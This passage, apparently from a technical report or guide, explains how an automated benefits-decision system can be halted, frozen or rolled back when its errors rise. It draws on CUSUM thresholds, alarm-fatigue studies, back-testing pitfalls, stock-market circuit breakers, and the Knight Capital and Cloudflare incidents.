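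Other studies give more mixed evidence of alarm fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million on-screen reminders to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, and repeated reminders about the same patient lowered it further. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months, though it would have if people simply got used to them. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm, and that time rose by only one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour.

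The number of needless alarms probably matters, but so does whether staff can tell at a glance which alarms are serious. None of these studies resembles a brake that fires once in several years. Two of the Swedish hospitals averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. The office's routine data checks are closer to the alarms in these studies, and Meta's engineers silenced alerts of that kind.

Unlike Knight Capital's warnings, an automatic halt works without anybody reading a message, but managers can still switch it off. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, some hospitals disabled alarms because the alarms had exhausted the nurses. The office can add this risk to the loss it counts for each false halt. If each false halt has a 10% chance of leading managers to switch the brake off for a year, and one fault occurs in that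 year, the expected loss is 10% of 880, or 88 wrong decisions. That raises the loss per false halt from 50 to 138 and the best interval from 9.4 to 26 years.

The people who choose the thresholds may not feel the effects of false halts. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, those responsible for hospital alerts feared a missed warning more than too many warnings, while the clinicians who received the alerts had come to override most of them.

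### One threshold or two

With a single threshold, the office must require as much evidence to investigate a problem as to stop the system, even though stopping is far more disruptive. Sadeghian and colleagues assumed in their simulations that an alert is a quarter as burdensome as returning to an earlier model. At the benefits office, half a day of one person's time spent investigating counts as the equivalent of two wrong decisions, compared with 50 for a false halt.

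The office can therefore set a low threshold that starts an investigation and a high one that halts the system automatically. If an investigation reliably finds a real fault, the cost formula also applies to the low threshold, and gives 2 × 3.77 / 20 = 0.38 years, or four and a half months, between needless investigations. The office can use the cautious threshold of 12.8 for the automatic halt. The table shows how long each threshold takes to react once outcomes start to arrive, with CUSUM set up for the fault in question. Its figures come from a closer approximation than the simple delay formula, which gave 3.4 and 50 days for the threshold of 12.8.

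| Error rate rises from 5% to | Investigation starts after | Automatic halt after |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 days | 3.1 days |
| 5.5% | 11 days | 46 days |

The automatic halt does not wait for the result of an investigation, so investigating adds no delay. If staff need a day to check the applications on which the live model and the frozen copy disagree, they can stop the 7% fault after 2.4 days, about 0.7 days before the automatic halt. If they are on holiday or ignore the alarm, the system still halts after 3.1 days. For the smaller fault, the investigation can bring the halt forward by 34 days and prevent 170 wrong decisions.

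Halting immediately at the low threshold would stop the 7% fault one day sooner than investigating first, preventing 20 wrong decisions a year. But it would also cause a false halt every four and a half months, doing about as much harm as 130 wrong decisions a year. Halting immediately is better when a day's harm would be very large or irreversible, or when the evidence is already clear, such as when a key input is missing for most applicants.

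Waiting to see whether an alarm persists is a poor substitute for investigating it. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives the example of a service that may fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days. If an alarm sounds only after the failure rate has been too high for an hour, a total outage uses up 140% of the month's allowance before anyone is alerted. If the service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, a rule that requires ten continuous minutes of failure never raises an alarm. Google instead bases the response on how fast failures use up the allowance. It recommends alerting an engineer immediately if 2% of the allowance is used in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day if 10% is used in three days.

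Both of Google's levels rely on people to act, so its guide doesn't show how well an automatic halt works as the upper level. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug-safety alerts in hospitals, found that single-site studies had shown that tiered alerts are feasible.

The low threshold can produce too many alarms if the office applies it to every metric separately. If each of seven independent metrics led to one needless investigation every four and a half months, the office would carry out about 19 a year, against one real fault. The office should set a yearly limit on needless investigations across all its metrics and divide it among them, giving the largest share to those that can reveal a fault before the outcomes are known.

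## Testing the brake on past data

The calculations so far assume that errors arrive independently at a known rate, which may not be true of the benefits office's real errors. A back-test runs the brake on records of those errors. Suppose the office has four years of records, with two known faults in the last three years. It wants to test a CUSUM brake on confirmed errors. Its target is at most one false halt in 9.4 years, the interval that minimised its costs.

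### Rebuilding what the system knew

The office first has to recover the data its system had on each day. The current database is unreliable for this because staff correct it over time. If the link to the tax agency failed for a day two years ago and the office later filled in the missing earnings, a check for missing values run on the current database would find nothing. The replay needs each row as it stood when the system scored it, the version of the model that made the decision, the date the outcome arrived, and the date of any later reversal on appeal.

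Next, the office separates quiet periods from known incidents. To measure detection delay, staff must work out from the logs when each fault began, not just when somebody noticed it. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by testing detectors on artificial data, in which they set the date of each change themselves (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026).

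The quiet periods are uncertain too, since they may contain faults that nobody noticed. If the replay raises an alarm in a supposedly quiet month, staff should check that month before they count the alarm as false. But people who search hard for a fault tend to find one, so it would be fairer to mix the alarm dates with random dates and have someone who doesn't know which are which review them all.

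### Running the replay

The office sets the threshold on the first year and tests it on the other three. If it used all four years for both, it could pick a threshold that avoids every false alarm and catches both faults, and the brake would be sure to pass. The office must also calculate the normal error rate from the first year alone. It leaves out that year's last 14 days of decisions because their outcomes arrived in the second year.

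Anyone testing a brake on past data should also write down beforehand what would count as failure. Sadeghian and colleagues did this when they compared ways of responding to a failing model. They predicted that their own method would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, and had to report that the results did not support this.

The replay then moves forward one day at a time, and the brake receives only the rows and outcomes that had arrived by that day. After each alarm, the office resets CUSUM's total to zero and resumes the replay after the days that the halt would have lasted. At the end, the office counts the false halts and the missed faults. For each fault the brake caught, the office records the delay and the number of extra wrong decisions before the halt.

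The count of wrong decisions matters because the average delay leaves out missed faults. A brake that catches only severe faults can therefore look faster than one that catches every fault. If the brake misses a 7% fault that staff notice after 60 days, the office should count all 1,200 extra wrong decisions against it.

### Using outcomes too early

The easiest mistake to make is look-ahead error, in which the replay uses outcomes before they had arrived. A typical data table stores each decision next to its outcome, so a program that reads it row by row counts Monday's wrong decisions on Monday, even if their outcomes arrived later. The table below shows how this error affects the number of extra wrong decisions before the alarm, using the simple delay formula and the threshold of 12.8. CUSUM is set up for an error rate of 5.5% in the first row and 7% in the others.

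| Error rate rises from 5% to | Outcomes used at once | Outcomes used when they arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 250 | 320 |
| 7% | 70 | 350 |
| 15% | 40 | 1,440 |

The mistake overstates the brake's performance most when the fault is severe, because nearly all of the real delay then comes from waiting for labels. It also reverses the ranking of faults by harm. The severe fault does the most harm, and only a faster metric, such as a data check, can reduce that harm. But when the test treats outcomes as known immediately, the severe fault appears to do the least harm, so the office might spend its effort on detecting small faults.

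*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how delays in receiving outcomes affect a monitor that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps later, with each step covering about 1.7 days. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, the simulation ended before the monitor raised any alarm.

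A uniform delay of 14 days is also a simplification. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) gave its simulated labels random delays and sent the same late error signal to every method it compared. A real replay should use the date each outcome arrived, because wrong decisions may come to light sooner than right ones. If errors surface after 10 days and the office confirms correct decisions only after 20, every known outcome from the last two weeks' decisions is an error, and a brake that calculated the error rate from those outcomes would get 100%. A replay with a uniform delay would not reveal this problem.

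Long delays in learning outcomes also shorten the usable record. Solozobov puts the delay at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions. An insurer that waits two years for outcomes can't yet score the last two years of its replay.

A program can check for look-ahead error. The replay software of Sadeghian and colleagues keeps separate clocks for outcomes and inputs, and it includes a test that no calculation based on outcomes uses a case too recent to have an outcome.

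### What a few years can prove

Suppose the brake catches both faults and causes no false halts in about three quiet years. This is the best possible result, but it proves little. If false halts occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

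Three years without a false halt are therefore compatible with a rate of about one a year. To confirm the target of one in 9.4 years, the office would need about 3 × 9.4 = 28 years without a false halt.

The evidence on detection is just as weak. A brake that catches 22% of all faults has about a 5% chance (0.22²) of catching two out of two, so this result supports a detection rate of only about 22% or more.

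| Faults in the replay, all caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% or more |
| 5 | 55% or more |
| 10 | 74% or more |
| 29 | 90% or more |

At one fault a year, collecting the 29 faults in the last row would take 29 years. If the brake missed one of ten faults, the supported rate would fall from 74% to 61%.

A short record can still expose a bad rule. The daily limit of 67 errors causes about four false alarms a year, so three quiet years of data would almost certainly reveal the problem. For the CUSUM brake, the office has to decide how many false halts would justify rejecting the threshold. A brake that meets the 9.4-year target still has a 27% chance of at least one false halt in three years, so one is not a good reason to reject it. The chance of two or more is only 4%, so the office could reject the threshold if it sees two.

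The office can learn more from the same three years of data by counting how often CUSUM's total crosses a lower threshold. With a threshold of 5.8, false alarms should come about every three months, or 12 times in the replay. If the office counts 40, its errors probably cluster or its estimate of the normal error rate is wrong, and the higher threshold will also cause more false halts than planned.

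US stock exchanges have had to set a brake with even less evidence, twice changing its threshold in response to a single event. Since 1988 they have had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all share trading when an index falls too far in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several trading firms, describes its history. The breaker first fired in October 1997, after a fall of 4.54%. The exchanges decided it was too sensitive and raised the first threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off the breaker, so they lowered the first threshold to 7%.

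### Getting more out of a short record

The office can create more incidents by adding faults to quiet stretches of real data. For example, it can pick a day and set recorded earnings to zero for a quarter of the applicants who have any. It then runs the stored model on the altered rows and compares the decisions with the known right answers. The altered rows also have to enter the replayed retraining when their outcomes arrive, or the test will miss the further damage caused by retraining on them. Sadeghian and colleagues built five of their 13 test streams from real data in a similar way, adding several kinds of drift and an episode of corrupted inputs.

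Injected faults have exact starting dates, and they can reveal which problems a monitor misses. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor that looked for unusual combinations of inputs never raised an alarm, although the classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Testing with injected faults relies on future faults resembling the injected ones. If the office starts the same fault on 100 different days and the brake catches it every time, the brake can detect that fault under many normal conditions, but it may still miss other faults. Injected errors may also follow a different pattern from real ones. Marking 20 random correct decisions a day as wrong gives an error rate of 7%, but the errors from a real fault might all involve the same employer or form.

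To study false halts, the office can cut its quiet history into blocks, such as months, and draw them at random to build long artificial histories. Blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring cases, which shuffling individual decisions would destroy. In the earlier example, where errors came in groups of five, the brake would raise a false alarm about every two weeks, but a shuffled record would suggest centuries between them. The blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts, and a January in the artificial history should come from a real January. The method also assumes that the record contains every kind of normal month, but the office has only three or four Januaries to draw from. If the record doesn't include a recession, the artificial history won't either, however long it is.

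Pooling data from similar offices can add real experience. Ten offices with three quiet years each have 30 years between them, slightly more than the 28 required. But pooling assumes that the offices all have the same false-halt rate and that their false halts are independent. If they share software or a tax agency, one disturbance could affect all ten on the same day. A good average could also hide one office with a badly set threshold.

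### A trial in which the brake does not act

Before relying on the brake, the office can run it on live data and record the alarms without halting anything. Three months without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 12 a year, so the trial is mainly useful for finding out whether the data reach the brake on time and whether staff can make sense of an alarm. It also helps check the back-test, because a live brake can't use future outcomes. If the office later replays the same three months and gets alarms on different days, the replay contains a mistake.

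The trial assumes that people will behave the same way once alarms have consequences. Staff have to investigate the alarms during the trial and stop the system by hand if they find a fault, since leaving it running for the sake of the test would harm applicants.

The halt itself needs a separate rehearsal. When the US circuit breaker fired four times in March 2020, the futures exchange CME had to stop its trading by hand. According to the MWCB Working Group, this took about a minute each time, and traders traded about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The services that distribute US share prices test the circuit breaker four times a year. While preparing for one of these tests in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a full-day halt, and later agreed on a common procedure.

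### How people react to a brake

A replay can't show everything that would have followed a halt, because the recorded data come from a system that kept running. An applicant's eligibility doesn't depend on the decision, so the benefits office can run the last approved version on the stored applications and count its errors. But it can't learn from a replay how staff would have coped with a suspension, or whether applicants would have given up waiting.

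People who know about a brake may also change their behaviour before it fires, which would make even the replayed alarms unreliable. China's stock-market circuit breaker is the clearest example. In September 2015, after a crash that summer, its exchanges proposed two thresholds in their *Notice Of Soliciting Opinions On Regulations Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2015). A rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would pause trading, and a move of 7%, which the exchanges described as "seldom reached", would end trading for the day. The final rule set the pause at 15 minutes.

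Past data already suggested that the breaker would fire often. That same month, China Securities Journal (2015) cited a count of 12 trading days since the start of July on which the market had moved by more than 5%. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, reported that the rule would have caused 20 suspensions that summer. Both figures come from a period when traders did not have to worry about a halt.

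The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 13:12. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and less than seven minutes later the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 09:42. Trading resumed at 09:57 and, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), stopped for the day at 09:58. The halts took effect slightly late. Tang (2016), a reporter for the newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, gives the actual falls that day as 5.38% and 7.21%, because some trades went through while the exchanges calculated the index and stopped their systems.

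After the first day, China's securities regulator said that the breaker had helped to calm the market. Two days later it suspended the rule from 8 January. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. According to Kankanews (2016), the regulator said that some investors had traded early as the index approached a threshold, which pushed the index there faster. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

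Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how it can arise. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some sell beforehand, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. As the market nears the threshold, prices become more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The researchers found the same pattern in trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, which let them study the market near the threshold without relying on the few actual halts (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). A falling market can also become more volatile for other reasons, so the breaker's effect is hard to isolate. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading spreads risk and how much is irrational speculation.

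Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied the Chinese case minute by minute. As the index approached the 5% threshold, further falls did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, but sudden jumps in the price of CSI 300 futures did become more likely. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. In a period without a breaker, when the index had moved far enough to trigger one, the distance to the imaginary threshold had no significant effect. A back-test measures this imaginary distance, so it could not have revealed the jumps. The evidence is limited because the main sample with the breaker contained only ten jumps, and the effect was not significant for one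 of the three futures contracts.

The MWCB Working Group, however, found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds in the US in March 2020. The index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, because the index had never come close enough. The evidence covers only a few days, and three of that month's four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to trade before them. But WFE, the exchanges' trade association, also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall.

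The difference may be that China's thresholds were closer to ordinary price movements. The US index had fallen by 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, while the Chinese market had moved by more than 5% on 12 days in little more than two months. Chen told Vereckey that a threshold too tight for a market's normal volatility could backfire, and that China needed wider limits than the United States. An operator that copies a threshold from a similar site faces the same risk.

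Applicants for benefits have little to gain from rushing ahead of a halt, so I would not expect a magnet effect of this kind at the office. But the staff who confirm errors may hesitate over doubtful cases if they know that three more confirmed errors will stop the system and leave them with thousands of applications. The office can reduce this risk by not showing them the current CUSUM total.

Once the brake is in use, its halts also change the data for the next back-test. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) shows that when a halt follows economic news, standard methods can't reliably measure how far the news moved prices. The benefits office can avoid a similar gap by keeping the halted version running on new applications without using its decisions. Two weeks later, the outcomes will start to show whether that version had become worse.

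## Freezing the last approved version

During a freeze, applicants to the benefits office still get their decisions on time, and staff keep their normal workload. But a freeze reduces harm only if the office restores everything the last approved version needs and that version makes fewer errors on today's applications than the one it replaces.

### What to restore together

Restoring the approved model also requires restoring its decision cut-off. Suppose the office granted applications that the approved version scored above 0.60. A later version gave lower scores, so the office lowered the cut-off to 0.50. If the office now restores the old model but keeps the new cut-off, it also grants every application that the old model scores between 0.50 and 0.60. Say there are 40 of these a day, and 30 of the applicants don't qualify. The office then makes 30 wrong grants and avoids 10 wrong refusals,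 a net increase of 20 errors a day, which is as many as the fault it was trying to stop was causing.

The code that prepares the model's inputs matters just as much. If the newer code supplies monthly earnings but the old model was built for weekly earnings, the model will treat every worker as earning about four times their actual pay and refuse many people who qualify.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a longer list for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory. The list includes the versions of outside tools, the switches that turn features on and off, the rules that send cases to one version or another, and the format of stored memory. If the memory has changed since the approval, the operator may also need a saved copy of it. Lonkar recommends testing the whole procedure in advance, but the list is a proposal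 that Lonkar has not tried on a working agent.

Stored state is easy to overlook when restoring an earlier version. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested automatic rollback, a return to the previous version, on a robot whose skills kept training. After a rollback, each skill kept its old record of its best result, which could belong to a version that had since been removed. Han and colleagues found that resetting even one piece of state can do serious damage. Their forecasting system responded to alarms partly by resetting the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Removing that step reduced the number of runs in which errors grew out of control from 60 to 1 out of 450. When outcomes arrived late, such runs were rare with or without the reset.

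The brake also has stored state. Suppose the fault begins on day 1 and the brake freezes the system on day 18. For the next 14 days, the office keeps receiving outcomes from decisions the faulty version made before the freeze, including about 70 errors a day. If CUSUM restarts at zero and counts these outcomes, it will cross the threshold of 12.8 again in about 3.4 days, and an automatic rule might then replace a sound version with an even older one. The system therefore has to record which version made each decision, and CUSUM should count only the restored version's outcomes, which start arriving two weeks after the freeze. Until then, the office can rely on its daily random checks and, if it ran a frozen copy beside the live model, on the copy's results.

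Restoring a version doesn't correct the decisions already made. By the time of the alarm, the faulty version has decided about 17,400 applications. The office can run the restored version on all of them and have staff recheck only those on which the two versions disagree. With 40 disagreements a day, as in the earlier example, staff would recheck about 700 applications, and the faulty version would be wrong on about 520 of them.

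### The old version has to be sound

Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million in 2012 involved old code that no longer worked. Its order router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC order, Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. The router was not a learning system, but operators of learning systems can make the same mistake.

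In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers, and nobody noticed that the eighth had been missed. The new code responded to a marker on incoming orders that had once activated Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, marked orders started the defective Power Peg code on the eighth server. Staff overlooked 97 e-mails that morning that described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

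Knight's staff in effect rolled back the seven working servers by removing the new code, but the incoming orders still carried the marker, so they started the defective code on those servers too. Nobody had tested that old code since 2005, and it was now handling orders meant for the new code. The SEC also criticised the firm for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

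If the benefits office approves a version every night, it will have approved 17 versions between the start of the fault and the alarm on day 18, and any of them may be bad. It would be safer to approve a version only once the outcomes of its decisions look normal. The last approved version would then be at least two weeks old, but the office would have evidence that it worked.

A bad version can also pass a check on its results. In the robot study, the researchers damaged three updates in each run by adding random noise to the model's parameters. The system adopted each update, then restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all three damaged updates in each of three runs but none in the fourth, where every drop stayed within the 15% limit. A later rollback in that run could have restored a damaged version.

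### It has to fit today's cases

A version that was sound when it was reviewed may no longer suit current applicants. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as credit and healthcare, automatic rollback "can silently restore a model whose known deficiencies motivated the retrain".

How quickly a frozen model loses accuracy depends on the data. In the researchers' comparison of responses to a failing model, a model that was never updated was right in about 69% of cases on weather records, almost the same as one retrained on a schedule. On readings from an insect sensor, where conditions kept changing and returning, it was right in about 17% of cases, compared with 54% for scheduled retraining. In the forecasting tests described earlier, however, frozen models beat adapting ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

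The office can measure this by running a frozen copy beside the live model, and it should keep counting the frozen version's errors during the freeze. Suppose the frozen version at first makes two more errors a day than a healthy updated model would, and the gap grows by two every week. After nine weeks the gap is 20 errors a day, and the freeze is doing as much harm as the original fault. A change in the law could widen the gap that much overnight.

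### The fault must not be in a shared part

During its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare tried two kinds of rollback. At 13:05 its engineers switched two services to an earlier version of the traffic software. This reduced the disruption but did not end it, because an oversized feature file affected that version too. Most traffic recovered only after they replaced the file with an earlier one.

Even then, the most recent earlier file might have been bad. For a time, the system produced either a good or a bad file every five minutes, depending on which part of the database answered the query. Cloudflare's engineers tested an old file before sending it to the whole network.

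*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports on rollback in embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. After an upgrade, the researchers introduced disturbances such as sensor noise and delayed movements. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, but task performance recovered only partly. One likely reason is that the earlier version faced the same noise and delays.

At the benefits office, the broken link to the tax agency is a shared fault of this kind. A freeze would stop the model from learning from the false zeros, but it would not correct the decisions.

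### Rules for automatic rollback

*Statement 36* of Australia's government standard for AI systems recommends that agencies return automatically to the last stable version after any failure they have themselves defined in advance as critical. For other failures, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do. The rollback plan should also protect data and limit its corruption. The statement contains no rule for faults that the stable version also has.

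After its November outage, Cloudflare (2026) adopted a rule for new files that its software can't read. The software keeps using the old file or, if that isn't available, lets traffic through without the feature that needed the file. This rule would have prevented the outage, but it doesn't help with a readable file that produces wrong scores. For those faults, Cloudflare relies on releasing files gradually, monitoring the results and automatically reversing bad releases.

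### A trial of automatic rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a full set of such rules on 13 data streams. Their controller could leave the model alone, retrain it, alert staff or roll back to the earlier model. It could not suspend automated decisions, so a model decided every case even when the inputs were corrupt. The results are therefore evidence about when to freeze, but not about when to suspend.

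The controller retrained the model only when a drift detector had flagged a change, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training period had arrived, and accuracy had fallen by at least five percentage points. If the detector had flagged a change but either of the other conditions was not met, the controller alerted staff and kept the current model.

Each new model then went through a canary release, a trial on a small share of cases before it decides all of them. It decided one case in five until 300 of their outcomes were known. Next it decided every case, while the old model made predictions in the background, until another 600 outcomes were known. To replace the old model permanently, it also had to be right in enough of the cases where only one of the two models was right, for example at least 55 out of 100.

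The controller rolled back if the new model was less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if it was less accurate than always predicting the most common answer, or if the input data was corrupted. Corrupted data could have, for example, a feature stuck at one value, too many missing values, or an average more than three standard deviations from normal. After a rollback, the controller stopped retraining for a while, and the two steps together amount to a freeze. The type of hold on retraining depended on the cause of the rollback.

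| Cause of the rollback | Type of hold | When retraining can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy | Soft | After 1,500 cases, or earlier if accuracy drops sharply, enough outcomes have arrived and the inputs are clean |
| Corrupted inputs | Hard | After 200 clean cases in a row, or after 5,000 cases at the latest |

Eight of the streams were real, covering electricity prices, weather, flight delays, forest types, poker hands and three sets of insect-sensor readings. The five streams with added faults had sudden, gradual or recurring drift, corrupted inputs, or corruption followed by drift. Outcomes arrived 800 cases late. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action, measured in wrong predictions. An alert's penalty was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and a rollback's was 20%.

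#### When retraining is cheap

When one retraining counted as heavily as one wrong prediction, a simpler policy, retraining either on a schedule or at every drift alarm, had the highest or joint-highest score on each of the 13 streams. Removing the canary release and rollback from the controller raised its score on 11 streams and lowered it on one. It made no difference on the poker data, where the controller never retrained. A rollback could start only during a canary release, so the researchers removed both together, and the test doesn't separate their effects. The scores probably rose because the canary release had been rejecting many new models that would have helped. On the forest data, the controller retrained about 60 times per run with the two features and 99 times without them.

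This canary release would also be slow, because the office would have to wait for outcomes twice. If a new version decided 200 applications a day, the office would need 1.5 days to collect 300 decisions and 14 more days to learn their outcomes. The second stage would take another 14.6 days. The trial would last about a month, during which nightly retraining would produce about 30 newer versions.

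Such a trial does limit the harm from a bad version. A new version with a 7% error rate would cause about 62 extra errors during the 15.5-day first stage, compared with 310 if it decided every application. The office could therefore use the trial for a few major updates a year, or for the version that replaces a frozen one.

#### When corruption is hard to see

The researchers expected rollback to be most useful when corrupted data got past the input check. To test this, they changed the units of some values in the flight data and deleted others, in amounts so small that the check caught only 0.5% of the corrupted cases. Poor accuracy triggered at least one rollback in 22 of 30 runs, but the controller still scored about 25,800 points lower than a policy of retraining at every drift alarm, on a stream of 539,383 cases.

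The corruption may not be the main reason for this. On the original flight data, without the added fault, the controller lost to the same policy by about 28,700 points. The researchers suggest that it trained on too few cases for its learning method, since it started training as soon as 70% of the outcomes had arrived. The test shows that rollback can fire on subtle corruption, but not that it prevents the resulting losses.

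#### When retraining is expensive

The controller did better when retraining cost more. On four streams, within some range of costs, it beat three simpler policies: retraining on a schedule, retraining at every drift alarm, and never retraining.

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Corruption followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
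| Sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

Frequent retraining was worthwhile below each range, while never retraining was better above it. Four other streams had no such range, and the result on the remaining five depended on which cases happened to be in the canary release.

A more sophisticated method retrained only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty for retraining. It outperformed the controller on ten of the 13 streams when that penalty was equal to ten wrong predictions or fewer. When the penalty was equal to 100 wrong predictions, the controller did better on five streams.

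The benefits office counts a working day as four wrong decisions, so a retraining would have to take about ten staff days to reach even the lowest of these ranges. Its automatic nightly retraining takes far less time. On this evidence, the office shouldn't put every nightly update through a canary release and rollback.

These results are less informative about an emergency freeze that fires once in several years. The controller rolled back about nine times per run on the subtly corrupted flight data and judged new models on a few hundred cases, whereas the office's brake would require much stronger evidence to fire. The trial also counted all errors equally, but the office considers a wrong refusal five times as bad as a wrong grant.

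The office can't simply copy the controller's settings either. Sadeghian and colleagues tested 21 changes to individual settings, and ten had opposite effects on the two groups of streams they compared. For example, sending 10% instead of 20% of cases to the new model raised the score by about 12,400 on one corrupted stream and lowered it by about 2,900 on the stream with corruption followed by drift.

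### When to end a freeze

A long freeze keeps a model from learning from corrupted data, but it can block retraining the model needs. Sadeghian and colleagues used separate holds to reduce this conflict and compared them with a single hold that always lasted 5,000 cases.

Their planned test was inconclusive because an unrelated rollback had changed the timing, so neither version was holding when the real drift began. They then built a new stream with 2,266 corrupted cases, 500 clean ones and a lasting drift. In all 30 runs, the hard hold ended 146 cases before the drift, while the fixed hold was still blocking retraining when the drift began. Accuracy over the whole stream was 67.0% with the separate holds and 62.5% with the fixed one.

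The researchers designed this stream to produce a difference, and they note that both holds would still have been in force if the drift had started 200 cases earlier. But the test shows that a release rule based on the cause of the halt can work where a fixed waiting period fails.

Before the benefits office ends a freeze, it needs clean inputs and has to remove the corrupted rows from its training data. In the earlier example, the tax link failed from day 1 to day 10, but the outcomes of the corrupted applications began to arrive only on day 15. If the office resumed retraining on day 12, after two days of clean data, without removing those rows, the model would start learning from the false zeros three days later.

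Waiting does not fix a bad update, so the office should keep the freeze until staff have found the cause and a new version has done better than the frozen one on the same recent applications. The office also needs to set a limit on the frozen version's error rate. If the rate exceeds that limit, the office has to retrain on data it trusts or stop using the model, even if the investigation is unfinished.

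### Resetting part of a model

Returning to an old version also discards anything useful the model has learned since. Researchers have measured this loss in image classifiers that adapt without known outcomes and can therefore collapse. One common safeguard resets all changed parameters to their original values at fixed intervals, after which the model starts adapting again.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, examined a model that was reset after every 1,000 batches of distorted photographs. They compared its accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 percentage points, and the others raised it by an average of 4.32 points. On average, a reset therefore immediately lowered accuracy by about two points, and after a drop the model needed an average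 of 214 batches to recover. Resetting was still worthwhile, because average accuracy on this very difficult test was 9.8% with resets and 0.3% without them.

The paper's method resets the model only when its predictions concentrate on a few classes more than usual. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin, and resets more layers when the problem is worse. About 38% of these resets also lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. Average accuracy on the same test rose to 17.1%.

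Both the timing and the extent of the resets contributed to accuracy. In a test with another adapting model, the full method reached 38.3% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 35.4% when the whole model was reset.

Waiting for stronger evidence of collapse could be worse than never resetting. In one test, average accuracy was 28.3% with a delayed reset, 36.9% with a prompt one and 35.9% with none. This is partly because the method averages past parameters to preserve what the model has learned, and a late reset lets corrupted values into that average. Unnecessary resets did little harm. Lowering the threshold caused more of them but still improved accuracy. False halts are a bigger concern for the office, since each one takes up days of staff time.

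A partial reset also produces a combination of old and new parameters that nobody has reviewed, so the result is not the last approved version. The office stores its training rows, so it has a simpler way to keep what the model has learned. During the freeze, it can remove the corrupted rows, retrain on the rest and compare the new version with the frozen one. If the tax link was down for ten days, the office loses ten days of training data rather than everything the model has learned since the last approval.

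## Suspending automated decisions, and when it beats freezing

Suspending the system protects applicants from faults that the last approved version shares, such as a broken link to the tax agency. But the benefits office still receives 1,000 applications a day, and any fallback also causes errors or delays. The office should suspend only when the fallback would do less harm than a frozen model.

### What decides instead

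Staff can phone an employer or ask for payslips, so they can decide correctly while the tax link is down. But somebody has to tell them about the fault, because the case system may show them the same false zero that the model received.

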